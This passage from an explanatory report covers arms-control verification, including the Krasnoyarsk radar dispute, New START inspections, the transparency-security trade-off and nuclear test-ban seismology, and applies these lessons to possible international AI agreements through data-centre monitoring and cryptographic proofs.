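# The limits of verification and enforcement in international technology agreements, and what partial oversight can achieve

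## What does it mean to verify an agreement, and how much certainty is enough?

Verification is how one party to an agreement judges whether another is keeping it. Governments developed most of its methods during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons. International bodies now apply related methods to civilian nuclear energy and the chemical industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Researchers there and elsewhere are asking what a treaty on artificial intelligence could borrow from this experience.

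A country that gives up a weapon, or decides not to build one, may be worse off if a rival secretly goes ahead. It therefore wants to know what the rival is doing, but the rival usually has reasons to keep that hidden, some of them innocent. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) starts with a parent who wants to know whether a child has brushed its teeth, which the parent can generally tell. Verification is harder with a nuclear-armed state, where information may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured, and Harack places AI towards the harder end of this range.

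### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing. Verification means judging from that information whether the party is complying with the agreement. Enforcement is what other parties do to prevent, stop or punish a violation.

*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) recounts a dispute from the 1980s that involved all three. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, each superpower could build large early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, so that neither could use them to run a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s, the United States detected such a radar through its monitoring, under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials replied that it would track objects in space, which the treaty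 allowed. The US government weighed the evidence and concluded that the radar broke the treaty. It raised the matter in the two countries' joint commission in 1983 and in public the following year, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and took the radar down.

The middle step of verification involves political judgment as well as technical analysis. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, Woolf (2011) describes how analysts sort and compare the raw data, and political leaders then decide whether the results show a violation. Because treaty language may be vague and the data ambiguous, this decision is "almost always a matter of judgment". Finding a violation also doesn't confer the power to act on it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the IAEA can report a state to the United Nations Security Council, but only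 the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force.

### The main tools

Most systems begin with a declaration, a party's own account of its relevant sites, stocks or activities. New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that was in force from 2011 to February 2026, required unusually detailed declarations. Each side gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifying number, listed where it was, and reported most changes within five days. Edward Ifft, a former US arms control official, counted more than 3,000 such notices in the treaty's early years.

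Countries check each other's declarations partly from outside, through national technical means. These are a country's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses without the other side's help. The phrase entered treaty language with the ABM Treaty, whose parties also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Later treaties made more visible to satellites. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, each side had to park mobile missiles in the open from time to time so that the other could photograph them. *New START Verification* (Thielmann 2010) lists this among several such measures.

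In routine inspections, inspectors visit declared sites. New START allowed each side ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight more at other sites. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. Under the earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of missiles, Soviet inspectors were stationed permanently at a plant in Utah and American inspectors at one in Votkinsk, Russia.

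A challenge inspection takes place at short notice at a site where another party suspects a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification.

Inspectors at a weapons base or a chemical plant may learn things that the agreement does not cover, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. The usual answer is managed access, which lets the host shield unrelated secrets as long as the inspectors can still establish the fact in question. In warhead counts, for example, the hosts covered the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Under START I, some Russian covers made even the counting difficult, and the negotiators of New START tightened the rule. According to the U.S. *Senate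 Executive Report 111-6* (2010), a host that wanted to use a new hard cover first had to show it to the inspectors and let them measure it.

These tools work better together. Russia had to announce 48 hours ahead that a new solid-fuelled missile would leave the factory, so the United States knew when to point a satellite at the gate. A missile that appeared without a notice or an identifying number would have been suspicious even if Russia was still within the overall limit.

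### Missed violations and false alarms

A monitoring system can fail by missing a real violation or by signalling one that never happened. Iraq is the standard example of a missed violation. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear facilities until the 1990s, and that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon by working at undeclared sites. Thielmann's example of a false alarm is the Soviet test site at Sary Shagan, where the Reagan administration suspected a powerful ground-based laser. American scientists who visited in 1989 concluded that the administration had vastly exaggerated what was there.

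Reducing either missed violations or false alarms tends to increase the other. Analysts who treat every odd satellite image as evidence of cheating will miss little, but they will also accuse states that are complying, and a government that believes a false accusation may rearm needlessly. *The politics of verification*, Allan Krass's 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, includes the need to hold down false alarms among the built-in limits on how sensitive any monitoring can be. Krass adds that evidence can prove that a state has broken an agreement but can never prove that it has complied completely, because a violation may have gone unnoticed.

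Inspectors can make large-scale cheating improbable. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a large missile force carries illegal extra warheads and that inspectors check *n* missiles at random. The chance that they find at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With ten checks, they would almost certainly catch a country that had cheated on half its missiles, and they would have a 65 per cent chance of catching one that had cheated on a tenth. If it had cheated on one missile in a hundred, the chance would fall below 10 per cent. The U.S. Senate committee applied similar reasoning to the START I inspections, though without the formula. It reasoned that a clean record became stronger evidence of compliance as inspections accumulated, and that it was stronger evidence against a large scheme than a small one.

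### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Certainty is impossible, so governments have had to specify how much confidence is enough. American specialists of the 1970s avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied something absolute, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). They instead asked whether verification was "adequate" and graded their confidence on a scale from high to very low. Verification was adequate if the United States could expect to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and cancel out the danger.

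The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University, shows why this seemed attainable for the treaty then before the Senate. A new strategic weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States could observe every stage except research. Even if it had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting each of the other four, the Soviet Union would complete them all undetected only about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), in a programme lasting about ten years. This calculation assumes that the stages are independent, which is generous, since a state that has learned to hide its tests may well be good at hiding its factories too. Detection is also less likely when a country builds more of an existing missile, because it has only production and deployment to conceal. On the same odds, it would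 succeed one time in four.

The Reagan administration considered "adequate" verification too lax a standard. Its officials argued that the Soviet Union broke rules even where it gained nothing militarily, and that the United States suffered politically if it ignored such breaches. They called for "effective" verification, which would also catch lesser violations that deserved a political response. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* (1987) went further, arguing that the old approach had failed to deter even serious violations. It cited a new Soviet intercontinental missile, the SS-25, as a violation of SALT II.

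But when the administration had to defend its own treaty, Woolf observes, its new standard was much like the old one. Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator and noted hawk, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence". He defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". By this definition, the time it takes to detect a violation (*d*) plus the time it takes to respond (*r*) must be less than the time the violator needs to gain a real advantage (*b*).

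Only *d* depends on monitoring. If a country can respond quickly, it can detect a violation late and still respond in time, and if a violation would bring no advantage for decades, even quite poor surveillance can be enough. The Senate committee could therefore call New START "effectively verifiable" in 2010 while conceding that the United States would still struggle to determine how many warheads Russia had deployed. American missiles and bombers had room for more warheads than they carried, and the United States kept spare warheads in storage, so it could answer a Russian build-up quickly. The Bush administration saw no need for any verification provisions in the 2002 Moscow Treaty, reasoning that both countries had already decided to make the cuts.

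Nitze's definition omits deterrence, as the Senate committee noted, although the best outcome of verification is that nobody cheats. It also does not cover violations without military significance. The Krasnoyarsk radar was probably one of these, since Podvig and Woolf judge it unsuitable for guiding a missile defence. The United States still pursued the matter, because a government that breaks one promise raises doubts about whether it will keep its others.

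Critics of New START complained that its supporters had lowered the standard for verification. The Obama administration argued that the treaty's inspections were better than none, and the Heritage Foundation's *Senate Must Scrutinize Deeply Flawed New START Verification Measures* (2010) called that a "ridiculously low standard". General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, defended the comparison. He told the Senate that without the treaty, Russia would face no limits and the United States would have to guess at Russian forces, and so would build too little or too much. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since Chilton's argument concerns whether to ratify the treaty and Heritage's concerns whether it could be called "effectively verifiable". An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) had already suggested separating these questions. It said that if effective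 verification is impossible, a government should say so plainly, and may still join the agreement if it judges that to be in its interest.

### Scoring 31 agreements

How demanding have verification systems been in practice? Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, which grew out of a research sprint in April 2026, scored 31 arms control agreements in the Uppsala database on a scale from 0 to 100. They wanted to know whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. The score combines six variables:

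- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- the depth of access that inspectors get (2.0)
- whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
- whether an independent body or the parties themselves inspect
- provisions on national technical means

The last two variables carry less weight, because Wan and colleagues regard them as institutional background that does not directly verify anything.

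| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| JCPOA (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (1992) | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
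| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score an average of 13.97 points more than agreements on low-risk ones, so verification does rise with danger, but loosely. Nearly 40 points separate START I from the Biological Weapons Convention, though both deal with weapons of mass destruction, and Open Skies, which limits no weapon, scores above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences to politics. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to insist on strict checks, whereas negotiations among many states tend to produce weaker ones. That is plausible, but the score includes no measure of political conditions, so it cannot test the idea. The weights are also a matter of choice, and users can change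 them in the online version of the tool.

The score is based on what negotiators wrote down, which may differ a good deal from what states later did. The INF Treaty ranks third among the leading agreements, but its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty open to violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. New START scored higher still, but Russia stopped admitting inspectors years before the treaty expired.

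Baker reviewed how well nuclear verification systems had detected cheating and found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, while several weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. Good design seems to help, though his review could not include violations that nobody discovered. Detection also depends heavily on what inspectors are looking for. The ABM Treaty gave neither side an advance right to inspect the other's sites, but the United States still found the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, because a building that large is hard to hide from satellites.

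## Why are some technologies harder to verify than others?

Agreements to limit weapons are rare. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Yet arming is expensive. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of its economic output. Two rivals that build weapons to match each other end up in roughly the same position but poorer, so both should prefer a deal.

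Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a country could prove it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but that countries refuse because the inspectors would also learn how to attack them. They therefore find the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, incomplete.

### The transparency-security trade-off

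Their model has two states. State B may try to build a new weapon, and state A wants to prevent this. In each period, an attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. Under a deal, B refrains from trying and A rewards it with better terms in their other disputes. The most that A can offer is the surplus *S*, which is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Leaving out the model's discount for the future, B keeps the deal only if

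[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

where *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught it cheating. The left side is what B can expect to lose. It multiplies the surplus by the chance that A finds out, either because the attempt succeeds and B reveals the weapon or because it fails and A detects it. The right side is what B can expect to gain, minus the cost of trying.

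Suppose the surplus is 10, and an attempt to cheat costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the weapon is worth 50 to B, cheating has an expected value of 4, and A must be able to detect at least a third of failed attempts. If the weapon is worth 80, A must detect at least two-thirds. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is higher for a ban on nuclear weapons than for a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power more under a ban.

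Sometimes A can meet the requirement with its own satellites and spies, and the two sides can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to open itself to inspection. Openness raises *τ*, but it also improves A's prospects in a war, since inspectors may learn where B is weak. Beyond some level of openness, A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, so B will not allow that much. This upper limit is the security requirement. If it lies below the minimum that A needs, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, so they cannot make a deal.

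In the model, if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. This result depends partly on the assumption that inspectors raise no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because A might punish B when B had complied. Since analysts who try to miss fewer violations tend to raise more false alarms, this problem may matter more in practice than in the model.

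### Iraq's palaces and Britain's empty cupboard

Iraq is a stark example of how weapons inspections can threaten to expose other secrets. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated how the programmes were hidden would also learn how he was protected. Saddam had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

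Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That goes further than their evidence, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam during these years and might not have been satisfied by any inspection.

The evidence from the years between the world wars is easier to accept because it includes both a success and a failure. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections. Shipyards built these ships in the open over several years, so spies could watch them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and its government did not want France to see what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then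 have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

Together with the Cold War, these cases involve almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races in which the trade-off appeared, not how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two properties of a technology determine how severe the trade-off is.

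Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions of a technology differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how fast a country could convert one into the other. If distinguishability is low, the other side needs more monitoring to be sure of compliance.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one item will see many others, so each inspection reveals more information.

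Vaynman and Volpe applied these two measures to 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some technologies changed over time, so there are 29 episodes in all.

| Technology | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, low integration | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970; satellites before 1970 |
| Distinguishable, high integration | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
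| Indistinguishable, low integration | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical technology (agreements); rockets before 1970 (none) |
| Indistinguishable, high integration | 5 | 1 | Biotechnology since 1953 (agreement without verification); cyber weapons and recent drones (none) |

In the second group, countries usually relied on their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go. In the third, they accepted intrusive inspections of a narrow activity. The last group is called the "dead zone" because countries there need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them.

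Distinguishability appears to matter more than integration. All 18 distinguishable episodes led to some agreement, compared with 4 of the 11 others. But any limit on military use counts as an agreement, and the victors of a war imposed three of the 18 on defeated countries. The classification also involves judgment. Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same on both measures, with narrow military use and wide civilian use, but they put only biotechnology in the dead zone, which happens to fit the outcomes. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an intrusive inspection system, although chemical companies pressed for limits that would protect their trade secrets.

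Cases in which a technology changed are better evidence, because the countries stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and asked to inspect missile and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space launches. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s its missiles stood in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and still used well-known launch sites above ground. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the talks that produced the first limits on these missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the changes in the rockets mattered more. If they are right, countries can make a weapon easier to limit by building and basing it so that others can recognise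 it.

Military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered a civilian vehicle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the inspections it would require might disclose too much. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, while the same two governments agreed on limits for missiles.

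### A silo, a fermenter and a data centre

Missile silos are among the easiest military installations to monitor because they are large, stay in place, and have no civilian use. Satellites can count them without anyone entering the country, and the count reveals little about the owner's other forces. Counting the warheads on each missile is harder, which is why the later treaties needed inspectors.

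A fermenter is a tank for growing microbes that can be used to make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Satellites cannot detect it, and an inspector standing beside it may not be able to tell what it is for, because civilian and military production use the same equipment and a plant can switch between them. To learn more, the inspector would have to take samples and read production records, which may contain valuable commercial secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that ordinary political disputes also helped defeat the proposed inspection system for biological weapons, but the nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

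Software is even harder to verify. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because any sign of military purpose would be hidden in the code and because armies and companies will use similar systems for almost everything. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that weapons inspectors have relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are studying how these systems work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

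The data centres where companies train AI are easier to observe. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places them "between the cases" of the silo and the fermenter. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs a lot of power and cooling and depends on a few suppliers. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Its existence is therefore fairly distinguishable but its use is not, and integration is high in both respects. Limiting the size of data centres would resemble limiting warships, while limiting what they compute would be much closer to the dead zone.

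Applying Vaynman and Volpe's findings to chips is an extrapolation, because they left out anything that is only a component of a weapon, including microprocessors, and so their data contain no direct precedent. Nuclear technology is the most encouraging comparison. A uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, and the two uses look the same from outside. Countries still accepted inspections because nuclear plants stand apart from other industries, so an inspector learns little about the rest of the economy or the armed forces. By the same logic, a country could make AI inspections safer for itself by moving the work that an agreement covers into separate data centres.

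For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that countries limit behaviour, such as particular kinds of attack, rather than what each side possesses. Other countries can often observe an attack without inspecting anyone's computers, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

### Why better sensors can make agreement harder

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that whether better sensors solve verification problems depends on whether they need the other side's permission. A satellite photographs a military base whether or not there is a treaty, so using the picture to check a treaty creates no new risk. Small, cheap satellites should therefore widen the range of things that countries can agree to limit.

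A sensor inside the inspected country is different because a more powerful one is more likely to detect a violation but may also collect more unrelated information. In the earlier model, such a sensor can help A reach the minimum it needs while exceeding the maximum B will allow.

Much depends on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that the host can verify what a tool is able to collect and what it has collected. A fixed camera allows good control because the two sides can agree on where it points and how sharp its pictures are. A drone is harder to control because it can leave its agreed path. The host can choose a human inspector's route and confiscate the inspector's notes, but cannot stop the inspector from looking around or find out what the inspector remembers.

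Vaynman considers AI the worst of the tools she examines. The host cannot know which harmless-looking data will become revealing once a rival's AI combines them with other sources. The rival could reassure the host by explaining how its system works, but that would reveal its own secrets. Her assessment was a forecast, since no arms control system was using AI in this way, but less advanced tools had already caused similar disputes. The Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights with agreed sensors and visible flight paths. American critics still complained that Russia was using the flights to study critical infrastructure, though many experts doubted this, and the United States left the treaty in November 2020.

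### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these problems reinforce one another. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any AI training run above a certain amount of computing before it starts. To check the declarations, monitors might ask for records of chips, network traffic and how heavily each cluster is used. Even summary figures could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

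Each country therefore restricts what it hands over, which makes the other side less sure that the country is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stronger proof. Providing it requires more access, which increases the fear of spying again. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it helps monitors both find violations and infer secrets.

Daley gives no example of this loop running to completion, and the opposite happened in the negotiations over the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile facilities. American officials eventually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. They asked for less, and the two sides reached a deal in 1987. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar argument inside the US government in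 1984, when the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed a plan for chemical weapons inspections because it would have opened their own sensitive sites. They also report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have refused itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse first. The loop is probably strongest when the side demanding more access does not expect to have to grant the same access itself.

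Soviet political leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, whose exposure would be embarrassing but not dangerous. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends partly on what leaders believe, and the same missiles that were impossible to limit in 1983 could be banned in 1987.

### Can inspectors check compliance without learning secrets?

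Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Critics of the pessimistic view can point to managed access, trusted third parties and cryptographic proofs as ways of doing this.

Managed access has the best record. For the INF Treaty, the United States designed a sensor to show whether missiles leaving a Soviet plant were of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles made there. The question was narrow and physical, and both sides accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations elsewhere. There is less evidence about harder cases. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention would provide some, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that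 none has ever taken place.

A trusted third party could in theory remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a country complies. But both sides have to believe that it will keep the rest secret. In Iraq, the CIA reportedly exploited inspectors who worked for a United Nations commission. The IAEA has had more success. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, though only from a single industry. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which made a Soviet attack less likely.

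The newest approach is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Researchers have adapted the idea to nuclear warheads, so that inspectors can confirm that two objects match without learning their design. For AI, such proofs are promising but incomplete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that earlier versions did not hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes a proof that hides the system, but warns that the public rule used to check the system may be specific enough to reveal it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the computation needed to prove which model produced an answer, but gives a weaker guarantee. It can catch a substitute model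 only if the substitute behaves very differently.

More research may fix some of these faults, but others are not really cryptographic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to show that a given cluster ran nothing undeclared, but even a perfect proof would not rule out a second cluster unknown to inspectors. As Daley acknowledges, a proof also cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

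Sometimes the evidence of compliance is also the information a country needs to keep secret. If an agreement requires countries to reveal where their military bases are, it gives each side a list of targets, and no filter can prevent that. Counting a country's AI chips would likewise show its rival how much computing power it could mobilise.

Where separation is possible, each side still has to trust the tool that performs it. Vaynman suggests that rivals build such tools together from the beginning, so that both know what the tools can and cannot collect. American and Soviet scientists cooperated like this even when relations were tense. Daley also recommends joint testing before governments commit to negotiating positions. He cites as a precedent the scientists who developed the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, but they took two decades, which he considers far too slow for AI.

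## What happens when a violation may be too small to detect?

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and instruments in other countries can detect the shaking. Governments can therefore monitor a test ban from far away, without the access that makes many other agreements hard to accept. This works very well for large explosions, but small ones produce signals too weak to interpret with confidence. Governments have argued since the 1950s about how much this matters.

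### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

To tell an explosion from an earthquake, seismologists look first at the types of waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along the direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. A high ratio of compressional to shear waves therefore suggests an explosion. Depth is another clue, because many earthquakes start ten kilometres down or more, far deeper than anyone has buried a nuclear device.

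These clues become less reliable as events get smaller. Dozens of stations detect a large event, and analysts can work out its position and depth by comparing when the waves arrived at each. A small event may rise above the background noise at only one or two stations. Analysts also have far more small events to sort through, because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, and mining adds non-nuclear explosions.

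Radioactive material is the clearest proof of a nuclear test, because earthquakes and mining don't produce the same mixture that a nuclear explosion does. But an underground test may release very little of it into the air. Inspectors at the site would have a better chance of finding some, which is why on-site inspections became a central issue in the first test-ban negotiations.

### Three inspections or seven

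In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, but the gap in numbers came to represent the dispute. Neither number came from a seismologist, as Daley points out, and each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept.

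Seismology could not have settled how many inspections would be enough. Suppose that 50 ambiguous tremors occurred in the Soviet Union in a year and that one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose tremors at random would find the test 14 per cent of the time with seven visits and 6 per cent of the time with three. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Seven visits are clearly better than three, but the figures don't show that seven would be enough and three too few.

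The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that seemed to require inspectors. It reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (German Institute for International and Security Affairs, SWP, 2026) puts the eventual totals at 1,054 American and 715 Soviet tests. Most took place underground after 1963.

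Daley draws a broader lesson from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. The measurable limits of instruments make some positions untenable, but they do not determine how much of the remaining risk a government should tolerate. One example is decoupling, in which setting off an explosion inside a large underground cavity weakens its seismic signal. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a complete test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters emphasised how difficult evasion would be and what a country risked by getting caught.

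Gallagher's argument still allows some standards to be more reasonable than others. A government can defend its choice of standard by estimating what a rival would gain from a hidden test. That estimate concerns weapons and strategy, so the government cannot get it from better seismometers.

### A false alarm at 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. Explosions near this limit were easy to detect from abroad but hard to measure, because each side had to estimate the size of the other's tests from their seismic magnitude.

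Seismologists use a formula of this kind:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that seismologists estimate from explosions of known size. The value of *b* is about 0.8, so a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by about 0.8. The value of *a* depends on the rock around and beneath the test site. American scientists knew it best for Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs part of the signal. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, had older, colder rock that carried the waves better, so an explosion of the same yield produced a higher magnitude there.

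If the difference was 0.4 units of magnitude, an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about three. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of more than 450. American analysts did correct for the difference in rock, but for years their correction was too small. Partly because of these estimates, the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

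This kind of error is especially dangerous because more data do not remove it. Random errors tend to cancel out over many tests, but here every reading was too high for the same reason, so a series of legal tests looked like a pattern of cheating. To correct the error, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site in 1988 with instruments placed close by, which gave both an independent check on their seismic estimates.

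The accusations helped delay the treaty's ratification. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of posts by specialists, describes the treaty as stuck in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. It entered into force only in 1990, with new rules for measuring large tests on site. Both governments had said in the 1970s that they would respect the limit in the meantime, so the treaty probably restrained them even before it was ratified.

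### A complete ban that nobody can fully monitor

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. Its negotiators set no minimum yield because they did not want to create a loophole. This removed the old argument over measurement, but it also guaranteed that the treaty would forbid some explosions too small for monitors to identify.

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network that monitors vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive material. By February 2026, 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities had been certified. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Its designers had aimed for a threshold of 1,000 tonnes.

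The detection threshold varies by location. At a known test site, analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions. Two experts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, estimated in 2020 that such comparisons might reveal underground explosions of a few tonnes or less. To avoid them, a country would have to test somewhere new, where unusual construction might attract attention.

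The network can also clear a country of suspicion. Social media users claimed for more than a year that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, rejected the claims in 2026, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, so no state can demand an on-site inspection, the treaty's main tool for resolving doubts about small events. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reports 179 ratifications. But 44 named states must all ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because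 of doubts that anyone could verify it.

### Lop Nur, 22 June 2020

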